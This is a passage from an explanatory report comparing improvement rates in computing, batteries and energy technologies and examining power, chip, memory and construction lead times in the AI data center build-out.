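Energy technologies also improved exponentially, but more slowly. Individual devices reached a plateau, but others then replaced them, as lithium batteries replaced lead-acid ones. Engine power per dollar was the only measure that had barely improved in 60 years. Koh and Magee suspect that manufacturers used the gains to make engines cleaner, quieter and more economical, which this measure does not reflect.

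A technology can improve quickly and still lag behind the alternatives. The energy that capacitors store per kilogram grew by 14.8% a year, yet the best capacitors stored only about a hundredth as much per kilogram as the best batteries.

Information technology was already improving faster than energy technology in the nineteenth century, which counts against the common explanation that energy technology is older and has used up its easy gains. Koh and Magee propose another possible explanation, that information machines are easier to split into independent parts. Engineers can redesign a memory chip without redesigning the screen, because the two exchange only tiny signals. The parts of an engine exchange heat, force and vibration, so changing one means reworking its neighbours. Koh and Magee haven't ruled out other explanations, such as differences in demand. If they are right, simulation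 software could help energy technology a good deal, because it lets engineers check how parts affect each other before building anything.

### Experience curves

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, measured progress by cost instead. They collected the inflation-adjusted unit cost and yearly production of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They then tested several formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year, forecasting later years and comparing the forecast with what happened.

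Two of the formulas matter most here. A generalised form of Moore's law makes cost depend on time, and Wright's law makes it depend on everything produced so far:

Moore: cost = B × e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = B × x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is cumulative production, and B, m and w are constants that differ between technologies. Wright's law describes an experience curve, in which unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacture. *From Sputnik to Starship* estimates w at 0.34 for space launch, so each doubling of the total payload capacity launched cuts the cost per kilogram by 21% (2^(−0.34) ≈ 0.79).

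Wright's law gave the best forecasts in the test by Nagy and colleagues, but only by a small margin. Cumulative production usually grows exponentially, so x = e^(gt). Substituting this into Wright's formula gives cost = B × e^(−wgt), which is Moore's formula with m = wg. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirmed that the two laws forecast almost equally well and usually err in the same direction.

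Whether costs fall with time or with production still matters for policy. In the first case, a country can wait for cheap batteries, but in the second, somebody has to build the expensive ones first. Ordinary data can't settle this, because falling costs also raise sales. War is a better test, since military orders rise for reasons largely unrelated to price. A study of military products in the Second World War found that experience and time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Jamasb (2007) likewise found that simple experience curves overstate the effect of learning for energy technologies, particularly newer ones.

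Computing follows the same formulas as everything else in the database, but with a steeper slope. The database probably makes progress look more common than it is, because a technology needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data to enter it, and most failures never accumulate that much. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the great majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, because drilling and mining have improved while the easy deposits have run out. Nuclear power has become more expensive. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries are among the few technologies whose costs have fallen by around 10% a year, compared with 40% to 50% for transistors and optical fibres.

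### Rates predicted from patents

Long records of performance or cost exist for only a small part of technology. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to estimate improvement rates for the rest from 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. They sorted the patents into 1,757 fields by combining the American and international classification systems, and scored each patent for centrality, which is how often it lies on the citation chains connecting earlier patents to later ones. Fields with central patents tend to improve quickly, perhaps because they borrow more from advances elsewhere.

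For 30 technologies, researchers had already measured the rate of improvement. Singh and colleagues used those to fit a formula for the rest. Leaving out a small statistical correction, it is

yearly rate = e^(6.217X − 4.974)

where X is the field's average centrality, on a scale from 0 to 1. A field at 0.25 would improve by about 3% a year, one at 0.5 by about 15%, and one at 0.75 by about 73%.

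| Field | Estimated improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Network management software (the fastest) | 228.8% |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% |
| Combustion engines | 14.0% |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% |
| Electric motors | 8.8% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% |
| Mechanical hair removal and skin treatment (the slowest) | 1.9% |

The 1,757 technology fields improve by an average of 19% a year, but a few very fast fields raise the average, and more than 60% of fields improve by less than 12.5%. Only 201 improve faster than the 36.5% a year that Singh and colleagues give for integrated circuits, and most of the fastest involve software or telecommunications.

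The ranking of technologies is more reliable than their estimated rates of improvement. Koh and Magee found that the power per kilogram of electric motors improved by 2.6% a year, about a third of the patent estimate. For batteries they found around 3% a year, about a quarter of the patent estimate. Some of the difference comes from comparing different periods and measures, but the formula is also imprecise. In earlier work on the same 30 technologies, centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. Software estimates are the hardest to check because few people have kept long records of software performance.

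### Koomey's law

Improvement in computing's energy efficiency has itself slowed. Koomey's law describes the growth in the number of computations a machine can do per joule of energy. That number doubled roughly every 1.6 years from the 1940s to about 2000. Koomey (2015), introducing the article *Efficiency's brief reprieve*, reports that after 2000 it doubled every 2.7 years for machines running at peak output. At the newer pace, efficiency rises about 13-fold in a decade, compared with about 80-fold at the older one.

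Gains in chip efficiency slowed mainly because voltages stopped falling much. Until around 2005, engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank a transistor, which cut the energy of each switch. But below a certain voltage, transistors leak too much current when they are off. Chips remain well short of their calculated efficiency limits, but lowering the voltage, the easiest way to approach those limits, is largely exhausted.

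Koomey also tracked "typical-use efficiency", which takes into account the hours a computer spends idle. This measure was improving faster because manufacturers had cut standby power. Data center chips that run near full load all day gain little from better standby modes.

Even the slower pace is 29% a year, about ten times Koh and Magee's rate for energy stored per kilogram. Phones and laptops have benefited greatly, because a fixed amount of computing needs a smaller battery each year. The energy needed to lift a suitcase or keep an aircraft in the air doesn't shrink in the same way.

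### Why batteries became cheap faster than they became light

The price of batteries has fallen much faster than their energy density has risen. Between 1990 and 2024, the energy stored per kilogram in the best cells rose about fivefold, or nearly 5% a year, while the price per unit of energy fell by about 99%, or nearly 13% a year.

The chemistry of the electrodes limits a battery's energy density. As a lithium-ion cell discharges, lithium ions move from one electrode to the other, and each ion lets one electron flow round the external circuit. A mole of lithium, about 7 grams, therefore delivers 26.8 ampere-hours of charge, whatever the cell's design. The energy delivered is the charge multiplied by the cell's voltage.

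Each electrode needs a material to hold the lithium. Graphite, the usual negative electrode, holds one lithium atom for every six carbon atoms, so the carbon weighs 72 grams per mole of lithium. A common positive electrode, a nickel-rich oxide, weighs 97 grams per mole, including its lithium. At 3.7 volts, these 169 grams of material deliver 99 watt-hours, or about 590 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg). Lithium makes up only 4% of the weight.

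Real cells store less than half as much. Some lithium has to stay in the oxide, because removing all of it would damage the crystal structure. The metal foils, electrolyte and casing add weight without storing energy. Better engineering can reduce these losses, but going beyond 590 Wh/kg requires lighter electrodes or a higher voltage. Higher voltages break down the electrolyte.

The same calculation gives the theoretical values for other chemistries, counting only the materials that react.

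| Electrodes | Theoretical maximum (Wh/kg) | Typical cells (Wh/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-acid | 170 | 30–40 |
| Graphite and lithium iron phosphate | 390 | 160–200 |
| Graphite and nickel-rich oxide | 590 | 250–300 |
| Silicon and nickel-rich oxide | 870 | 350–450 |
| Lithium metal and nickel-rich oxide | 1,050 | 400–500, mostly prototypes |
| Lithium and sulphur | 2,600 | 300–500, mostly prototypes |
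| Lithium and air, counting the oxygen | 3,500 | laboratory only |

In 2025 the American company Amprius was offering silicon cells at about 450 Wh/kg for drones and aircraft, and researchers at Tianjin University reported lithium-metal cells at about 600. The best battery in Koh and Magee's data, from 2005, stored 190. But the lightest cells often wear out after far fewer charges than a car needs, because silicon swells as it absorbs lithium, and lithium metal tends to grow needles that can short-circuit the cell.

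Petrol's figure of 12,000 Wh/kg excludes the weight of the oxygen needed to burn it. Each kilogram of petrol burns with about 3.5 kilograms of oxygen, which an engine draws from the air and expels with the exhaust. Including that oxygen reduces the figure to about 2,700 Wh/kg, close to the theoretical value for lithium and sulphur. Much of petrol's advantage over batteries therefore comes from not having to carry the oxygen. Lithium-air cells are also designed to draw oxygen from the air, but they keep it, so they become heavier as they discharge.

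No physical law sets a minimum price for storing a kilowatt-hour. A lithium iron phosphate cell needs at least 80 grams of lithium per kilowatt-hour, or about 420 grams of lithium carbonate, which costs around $6 at an illustrative price of $15 per kilogram. Manufacturers can also change the other ingredients. BloombergNEF's annual survey, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), puts lithium iron phosphate packs at $81 per kilowatt-hour and packs with nickel, manganese and cobalt at $128. Lithium iron phosphate stores less energy per kilogram, so part of the fall in price came from accepting heavier batteries.

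Some of the fall in prices also came from manufacturers accepting lower margins. BloombergNEF attributes the 2025 fall partly to factories in China making more cells than the country needed and competing fiercely to sell them. Prices can fall this way without any improvement in technology, and can rise again when demand catches up.

### An electric aircraft

How much energy density matters depends on the machine. An aircraft in level flight needs enough thrust to balance drag, and its drag equals its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. The energy needed to fly a distance R is therefore mgR divided by that ratio, where m is the aircraft's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Setting this equal to the useful energy in the battery gives

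range = battery mass fraction × energy density × efficiency × lift-to-drag ratio ÷ g

Take an aircraft in which batteries make up 0.3 of the mass, with an energy density of 250 Wh/kg (900,000 joules per kilogram), an efficiency of 0.8 and a lift-to-drag ratio of 17:

0.3 × 900,000 × 0.8 × 17 ÷ 9.81 ≈ 374,000 metres

The range is about 370 kilometres, but a half-hour reserve at 250 kilometres an hour takes up 125 kilometres, leaving about 245 kilometres for the trip. The formula also leaves out the extra energy for climbing and the weight of the battery's casing and cooling, which shorten the trip further.

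This formula gives a range of about 7,900 kilometres for the same aircraft with the same mass of kerosene and an engine efficiency of 0.35. The actual range would be nearer 9,300 kilometres, because the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, whereas a battery aircraft's weight stays the same.

Better software can improve several of these terms. Design programs can find wings with less drag and structures that leave more weight for batteries, and control software can run the motors and propellers more efficiently. Improving the mass fraction, efficiency and lift-to-drag ratio by 10% each would increase the range by a third, to about 500 kilometres. Efficiency can never exceed 1, so perfecting it would add only 25% to the range. Energy density has the most room to improve, but software can raise it only indirectly, for example through AI searches for new battery materials, which then have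 to work in a real cell.

### A humanoid robot

A humanoid robot that draws 500 watts can run for four hours on a 2-kilowatt-hour battery pack. At 250 watt-hours per kilogram, the pack's cells weigh 8 kilograms. If the robot weighs 70 kilograms and its power draw rises in proportion to its weight, doubling the pack raises the draw to about 557 watts, and the robot runs for 7.2 hours rather than eight.

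Software has more influence here than in the aircraft. Walking steadily over level ground requires almost no net work in principle, so most of the 500 watts goes to friction, computing, braking each step and using motors to hold joints in position. A gait that halved the power draw would double the running time on the same battery.

More efficient chips would help much less, because Amdahl's law applies to energy as it does to time. If the computers use 100 of the 500 watts, doubling their efficiency would extend the four hours to about 4.4, and chips that used no energy would extend them to only five.

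Falling battery prices help the robot in another way, because its owner can afford to keep a few spare packs charging and swap them every four hours. At average 2026 prices, a 2-kilowatt-hour pack would cost under $250, though small orders cost more. Swapping solves much of the robot's problem even if batteries never get lighter, but an aircraft can't swap packs in flight.

### Smil's argument, and the reply from solar and batteries

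Vaclav Smil, who studies energy and technology at the University of Manitoba, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* that computing has given people false expectations of how fast other technologies improve. He compares the 46% yearly growth of Moore's law with rates in other fields. American corn yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950. The efficiency of steam turbines in power stations rose by 1.5% a year over the twentieth century, and the energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010. Intercontinental travel sped up by 5.6% a year from the ocean liners of 1900 to the Boeing 707 in 1958, and has hardly sped up since. Smil concludes that gains in energy, materials and transport are mostly between 1.5% and 3% a year.

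These figures agree well with Koh and Magee's. They also show where Smil sometimes overstates his case. Steady growth of 2% a year is exponential, though at a lower rate than in computing. Yet the Faster, Please newsletter article *What's so funny 'bout peace, love, and exponential economic growth?* describes a later essay in which Smil dismisses exponential growth outside information technology as hype.

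Solar power is the usual counterexample. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections that nine groups of modellers had made for the cost of building solar power systems. On average, the projections had costs falling by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, or 23% over the decade, and none had them falling by as much as 6% a year. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade. The International Energy Agency's cost projections were also consistently too high. Wagenvoort (2026) writes in *A brief exploration of S-curves* that energy forecasts in general have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for replacing fossil fuels.

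The modellers built some of this pessimism into their models. Many of the models included a "floor cost" below which the cost of solar power could never fall, which in effect treated a guess about manufacturing as a hard limit. Real costs fell below one floor after another, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors.

Smil has a partial answer, since *Moore's Curse* counts solar cells and LEDs among the products that benefited from advances in microchips. Solar cells are semiconductors, and their makers inherited much from the chip industry. Batteries are a better counterexample because they depend on electrochemistry. McKerracher, of BloombergNEF, gives average lithium-ion pack prices of $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025, a fall of 16% a year. Koh and Magee, using data up to 2005, had seen no sign that lithium-ion would ever match lead-acid on cost.

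So Smil is right about the physical performance of batteries, which has improved slowly, and wrong if the argument extends to their price.

Smil also argues that equipment already in use takes a long time to replace. In *Moore's Curse and the Great Energy Delusion*, Smil (2008) noted that oil took about 50 years from the start of commercial production to reach 10% of the world's energy supply, and another 30 to reach about 25%. He predicted that no new energy source or type of engine would capture 20% to 25% of its market within a decade. The prediction was correct. In 2018, wind and solar together supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity, even though solar costs had been falling steeply for years.

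A technology can grow quickly and still take many years to replace its competitors. Way and colleagues found that solar output had grown by 44% a year for 30 years. Even at that pace, a source with 0.1% of a market of constant size takes about 13 years to reach 10%, and looks negligible for most of that time. Forecasters would have missed the change if they watched only market share, and expected it too soon if they watched only price.

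### What past trends can support

Extrapolation works best for the cost of a technology with a long record and growing production. Way and colleagues use a method that adds an error range to Wright's law. In about 6,000 hindcasts for 50 technologies, reaching up to 20 years ahead, the actual errors closely matched the predicted ones. But the ranges are wide. Nagy and colleagues used solar data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home systems. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents for 2030, with the top of the range 27 times the bottom.

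Long-term trends are a poor guide to any single year. In December 2025, BloombergNEF expected battery prices to fall again in 2026, but they rose by 5% to $117 per kilowatt-hour, as Kothari reported in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* (2026). The 2026 survey lists the 2025 price as $111, apparently after restating it for inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). Continuing the 16% yearly decline would have brought the price to about $93. Tariffs raised prices in North America by 16%, and China changed its battery taxes. Demand for stationary storage, some of it for AI data centers, raised the price of stationary storage packs by 23%. Battery prices were still 92% below their 2010 level in real terms, and BloombergNEF expects them to resume falling, but more gradually.

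Wright's law also predicts that costs fall more slowly as an industry matures, because cumulative output takes longer to double. When production grows by 50% a year, cumulative output doubles in under two years. When growth slows to 10% a year, doubling takes about seven years.

Physical limits do not show up in a trend until a technology gets close to them. If a cell that stores 250 Wh/kg improved by 5% a year, it would reach the theoretical maximum for graphite and nickel-rich oxide in about 17 years. The trend could continue after that only if manufacturers had already switched to another chemistry. Koh and Magee's century of data gives some reason to expect a switch, since new kinds of battery have repeatedly replaced old ones. But those past switches don't establish that lithium metal or sulphur will be next, or that the change will come in time.

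Past trends are also weak evidence about whether AI will speed up improvement. Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents in a field, a rough measure of research effort, explains only about 2% of the variation in how fast fields improve. Pharmaceuticals have the second-largest number of patents of any field but one of the lower rates of improvement. This suggests that the nature of a technology matters more than the amount of research devoted to it. But a comparison between fields can't show how much faster batteries would improve if AI gave battery research ten times as many capable workers.

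## Power, chips and construction in the AI data center build-out

However efficient AI chips become, they need a building with power and cooling, which takes longer to provide than the chips. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that a gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build. A new power plant in the United States takes about five years from applying for a grid connection to selling electricity, and a new chip factory takes three to five years to reach mass production. How long a project takes depends on which of these waits it can overlap or avoid.

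### What goes into a gigawatt

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) distinguishes IT power, which the computing hardware needs, from facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. At peak, facility power is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, so a site that draws one gigawatt supports about 710 to 830 megawatts of computing. That is enough for about 400,000 GPUs at the density NVIDIA plans for its Rubin chips.

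The best-known example is the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) puts its peak load at 1.2 gigawatts and its cost at well over $40 billion.

A developer begins with land, permits and an application to connect to the grid. The site also needs transformers, which lower the transmission line's voltage to a level that servers can use. Manufacturers build the large ones to order. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants to the grid. Gas turbines can take longer. S&P Global reported waits of up to seven years in 2025.

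Constructing the building is quick by comparison. The sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took, or were projected to take, 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI assumes that installing cooling, racks and networks takes 150 days after the roof is on, or longer if satellite images show that cooling or power equipment hasn't arrived. A cooling unit's true capacity can be half or double the estimate from these images, depending on fan speed.

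### How a grid connection works

Every power line and transformer has a maximum load. Before connecting anything large, the grid operator studies how the connection would change the flow of power, including in bad conditions such as a hot afternoon with a major line out of service. If some part of the network would overload, the operator specifies an upgrade, and the applicant often has to pay for it.

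According to Gillett, the median power plant waited less than 20 months to connect to the grid in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Mills (2026) reported in October, in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*, that the investment bank Goldman Sachs now puts the median time from application to commercial operation at roughly five years. About 2,600 gigawatts of proposed generation and storage are waiting to connect, more than twice the capacity of all existing US plants.

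Gillett blames the first-come, first-served queue, which leaves valuable projects stuck behind less important ones. Withdrawals make the problem worse. Suppose a line has room for 300 megawatts, and three plants of 200 megawatts apply in turn. The first fits. The second would overload the line, so the operator asks its developer to pay for a new line, and the developer withdraws. The study of the third plant assumed that the new line would exist, so engineers have to redo the study, and the third developer would now have to pay for the line. Developers also apply for more projects than they expect to build, because a place in the queue is valuable and applying early costs little by comparison.

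Data centers apply for power as customers, usually to the local utility, rather than through this queue, so the 55-month figure doesn't measure their delay. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centers, in Northern Virginia, expected large new sites to wait up to seven years. Elsewhere the wait can be much shorter, which is one reason developers have moved to places like Abilene.

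A two-year build is compatible with a seven-year wait for a grid connection because Epoch AI measures build times from the start of construction, and developers usually don't start until they have a plan for power. Its build times therefore describe the projects that found a connection or a substitute for one. Long waits mostly keep other projects from starting at all.

### A shortage of connections rather than energy

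Gillett argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but can't get it to them quickly. The country's power plants produce, on average, about 40% of what they could at full output. Some of the unused capacity is solar panels at night or old plants that are expensive to run, but much of it exists because utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks.

A new data center adds to demand in peak hours as well as quiet ones. If the region has no spare capacity at the peak, the grid operator must require new plants or lines, even though power is ample for the rest of the year. The new plants then have to wait in the queue to connect to the grid. Faster grid connection studies and data centers that can cut their demand at the peak would both help, but neither would do much about an overall shortage of energy.

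### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI chip has a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic dies and does most of this packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is made about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. A company with a place in the production schedule can therefore get chips in a few months, but waits are long when the factories are fully booked.

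The bottleneck has moved since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces the first shortage, in late 2024 and early 2025, to packaging. TSMC's packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold, from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025.

Memory became the tighter constraint in 2025. By the second half of the year, NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon were taking nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. All three major memory suppliers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three.

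Logic has been easier to get because phones and computers use it too. The four chip designers took only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, so they could outbid other buyers instead of waiting for new factories. That will get harder as AI's share grows and chips such as Rubin move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which phone makers also want.

In April 2026, C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, told analysts there were no shortcuts (Focus Taiwan; SemiWiki). A new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up production. Yet in October TSMC announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, less than two years later (Liu, *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*). TSMC already had other 3-nanometre plants planned, so it probably did much of the preparation before the announcement. It has also brought forward production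 at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027, and has nearly 25 building projects under way worldwide, according to a report from the same earnings call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

### Which steps can overlap

| Step | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making a chip in an existing factory | about 4 months | Epoch AI, for 2025 production |
| Fitting out a finished building | about 5 months | Epoch AI's working assumption |
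| Building a gigawatt data center | about 2.1 years | Satellite images, permits and company plans |
| Delivery of a large transformer | 2.5 to 2.8 years | Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025 |
| Building and ramping up a chip factory | 3 to 5 years | TSMC, April 2026 |
| Connecting a new US power plant | about 5 years | Goldman Sachs, October 2026 |
| Delivery of a large gas turbine | up to 7 years | S&P Global, 2025 |

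These steps would take around twenty years if a company did them one after another, but it can clear land, order transformers, book chips and wait for its grid connection at the same time. The project then takes about as long as its slowest step, so speeding up any other step makes little difference.

Some steps have to happen in order. A utility can't order equipment for an upgrade until its study has identified what is needed, and builders can't install racks until the building has a roof and cooling. Developers of large campuses open one building at a time so that some computing can start sooner.

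Companies have good reason to buy chips last. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, computing power that costs $1 billion today would cost about $670 million in a year, so a company that buys chips a year before it can plug them in wastes about a third of the money.

The most famous exception to long lead times is Colossus, the data center xAI opened in Memphis in 2024. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, outsiders estimated that the project would take 24 months, and the company finished it in 122 days. But xAI moved into an empty factory and relied partly on gas generators, so the 122 days don't include constructing a building or waiting for a full grid connection. The first phase also needed only about 150 megawatts. Colossus is good evidence that companies can fit out an existing building much faster than usual, but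 much weaker evidence that they can build a gigawatt site on open land as quickly.

### How fast capacity has grown

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of NVIDIA's H100, so it counts one of Google's latest TPU chips as about 2.3 H100s.

By this measure, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Better performance per dollar accounts for a factor of 1.49 of the yearly growth, and higher spending for the remaining factor of about 1.7. This closely matches the capital spending of the largest cloud companies, which has grown 70% a year.

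Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents work with long records of what they have done, which a chip has to read from memory as it generates text. More and faster memory can therefore raise the number of agents a chip can serve by more than the gain in its arithmetic speed would suggest.

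New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, was the largest site by IT power in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis had 946 megawatts and Abilene had 824. Epoch AI says about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of these three could easily be wrong. Colossus 2 had the most computing power, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

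Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing power has doubled faster, every seven months, because newer chips do more work per watt. Planned sites are not keeping up with either trend.

| Site | IT power now (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
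| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | below 824 | 2,263 | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | below 824 | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | below 824 | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |

If the power capacity of the largest AI data center kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3,600 megawatts by the second quarter of 2028. Microsoft expects to finish its Wisconsin site that quarter, with 2,263 megawatts. Any larger site finished by then would probably have to be under construction already, since building a gigawatt of capacity takes about two years. Companies could still extend an existing campus, though, and Epoch AI may have missed some projects.

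AI data centers worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Computing power is growing 2.6-fold a year and energy efficiency is improving about 40% a year, so power needs would grow about 1.9-fold a year if both trends held. At that rate, the world would add about 26 gigawatts in 2026.

Official forecasts show far slower growth. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that all data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That is about twice what they used in 2025, which means growth of 16% a year. The agency attributes three-quarters of the increase to AI, which would raise average draw by about 44 gigawatts over five years. A site's average draw is lower than its capacity, so the two sets of figures aren't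 strictly comparable. Even so, the agency's projection is plausible only if the growth in AI computing slows sharply before 2030 or efficiency improves much faster.

### A forecast that lead times would slow AI

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that lead times would cause such a slowdown. According to Epoch, investors won't spend a thousand times more on computing in one step when they don't know what it will earn. They prefer to increase spending about tenfold, see how much the resulting AI earns, and then decide on the next step. Each step requires bigger projects, which take longer to finish, so investors wait longer between steps.

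| Size of investment in computing | What the company must do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent GPUs | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy GPUs | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

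Epoch AI estimated from these figures that every tenfold increase adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would own a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

The five-year delay is longer than the rule seems to imply. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would give a delay of only about two years. Epoch AI gets five because it lets the delays accumulate as investment grows. The estimate is also sensitive to the delay added per tenfold increase, which the essay states inconsistently. The rule uses one year, but near the end the essay compares possible values of four and eight months.

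Reaching a trillion dollars in 2035 would require growth of about 1.5-fold a year. So far, growth has sped up rather than slowed to that rate. OpenAI's spending on computing, the source of Epoch AI's 2.2-fold figure, was growing threefold a year by November 2026. Anthropic's was growing fourfold and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's data center capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Outside forecasters expected it to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

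Some lead times turned out shorter than the essay assumed. It cited Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, then due in late 2029 or 2030, as an example of a four-to-five-year build. Epoch AI now expects Meta to finish it in 2028.

The premise about cautious investors has proved the least accurate. Revenue grew so quickly that investors didn't have to wait years for evidence of returns. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Cloud companies also build ahead of demand and rent capacity to AI developers, so the developers avoid much of the lead time. Epoch AI had acknowledged in 2025 that investors might find ways to judge returns without waiting, and that lead times might shrink.

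The argument about factories is still untested. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. They used perhaps 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and grow a third faster than the total, they will have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. Continuing to grow fourfold a year would mean more than doubling an annual bill that may reach $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. The trillion-dollar date could therefore still slip, but the delay would begin a few years later than the original argument implied and have a different cause.

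### Power or chips

Goldman Sachs is the most prominent proponent of the view that power is the limit on the build-out. Its October 2026 report forecasts that data centers' power demand will rise 170% between 2025 and 2030, and quotes Goldman banker Jason Tofsky, who calls power "probably the forever bottleneck". In May, the bank's alternative investments arm had gone further, arguing that the chip designers, memory makers and factories that earn about 90% of AI's profits are not among the physical bottlenecks that will decide whether AI can scale (Fortune, 2026).

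That second claim is hard to reconcile with the demand for chips. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that Wei told reporters in June that demand had outstripped what TSMC could supply and that the company was "trying not to become the bottleneck". TSMC planned at least $60 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from about $40 billion in 2025. Customers would be unlikely to offer SK Hynix money for new memory lines if they already had more chips than they could plug in. Goldman's investment arm also manages infrastructure assets, which would gain value if investors believed that power was the scarce input.

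Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The cost of power supports this view. Five years of electricity for an H100 costs about a tenth as much as the chip, so a company can afford to pay double for power if that gets its chips running sooner. Paying more won't get a transformer delivered immediately, but the company can buy smaller generators or a site farther from any city, or pay other customers to give up their place in line.

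China builds power plants much faster than the United States, but American export controls limit its access to advanced chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The gap is what one would expect if chips were a tighter limit than power in China, though one site can't represent a whole country.

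The two sides disagree partly because one is describing individual companies and the other the whole industry. Once a company has secured its chips, its site's opening date depends on power, and many executives who complain about electricity are in that position. The industry as a whole can't install more chips than the factories make. Through 2027, the memory shortage looks like the tighter limit on how many chips are installed, while power has more influence on where companies build. Power could well become the tighter limit after that, because memory and logic makers are expanding quickly and the queue for grid connections isn't getting much shorter.

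### Gas, batteries and flexible demand

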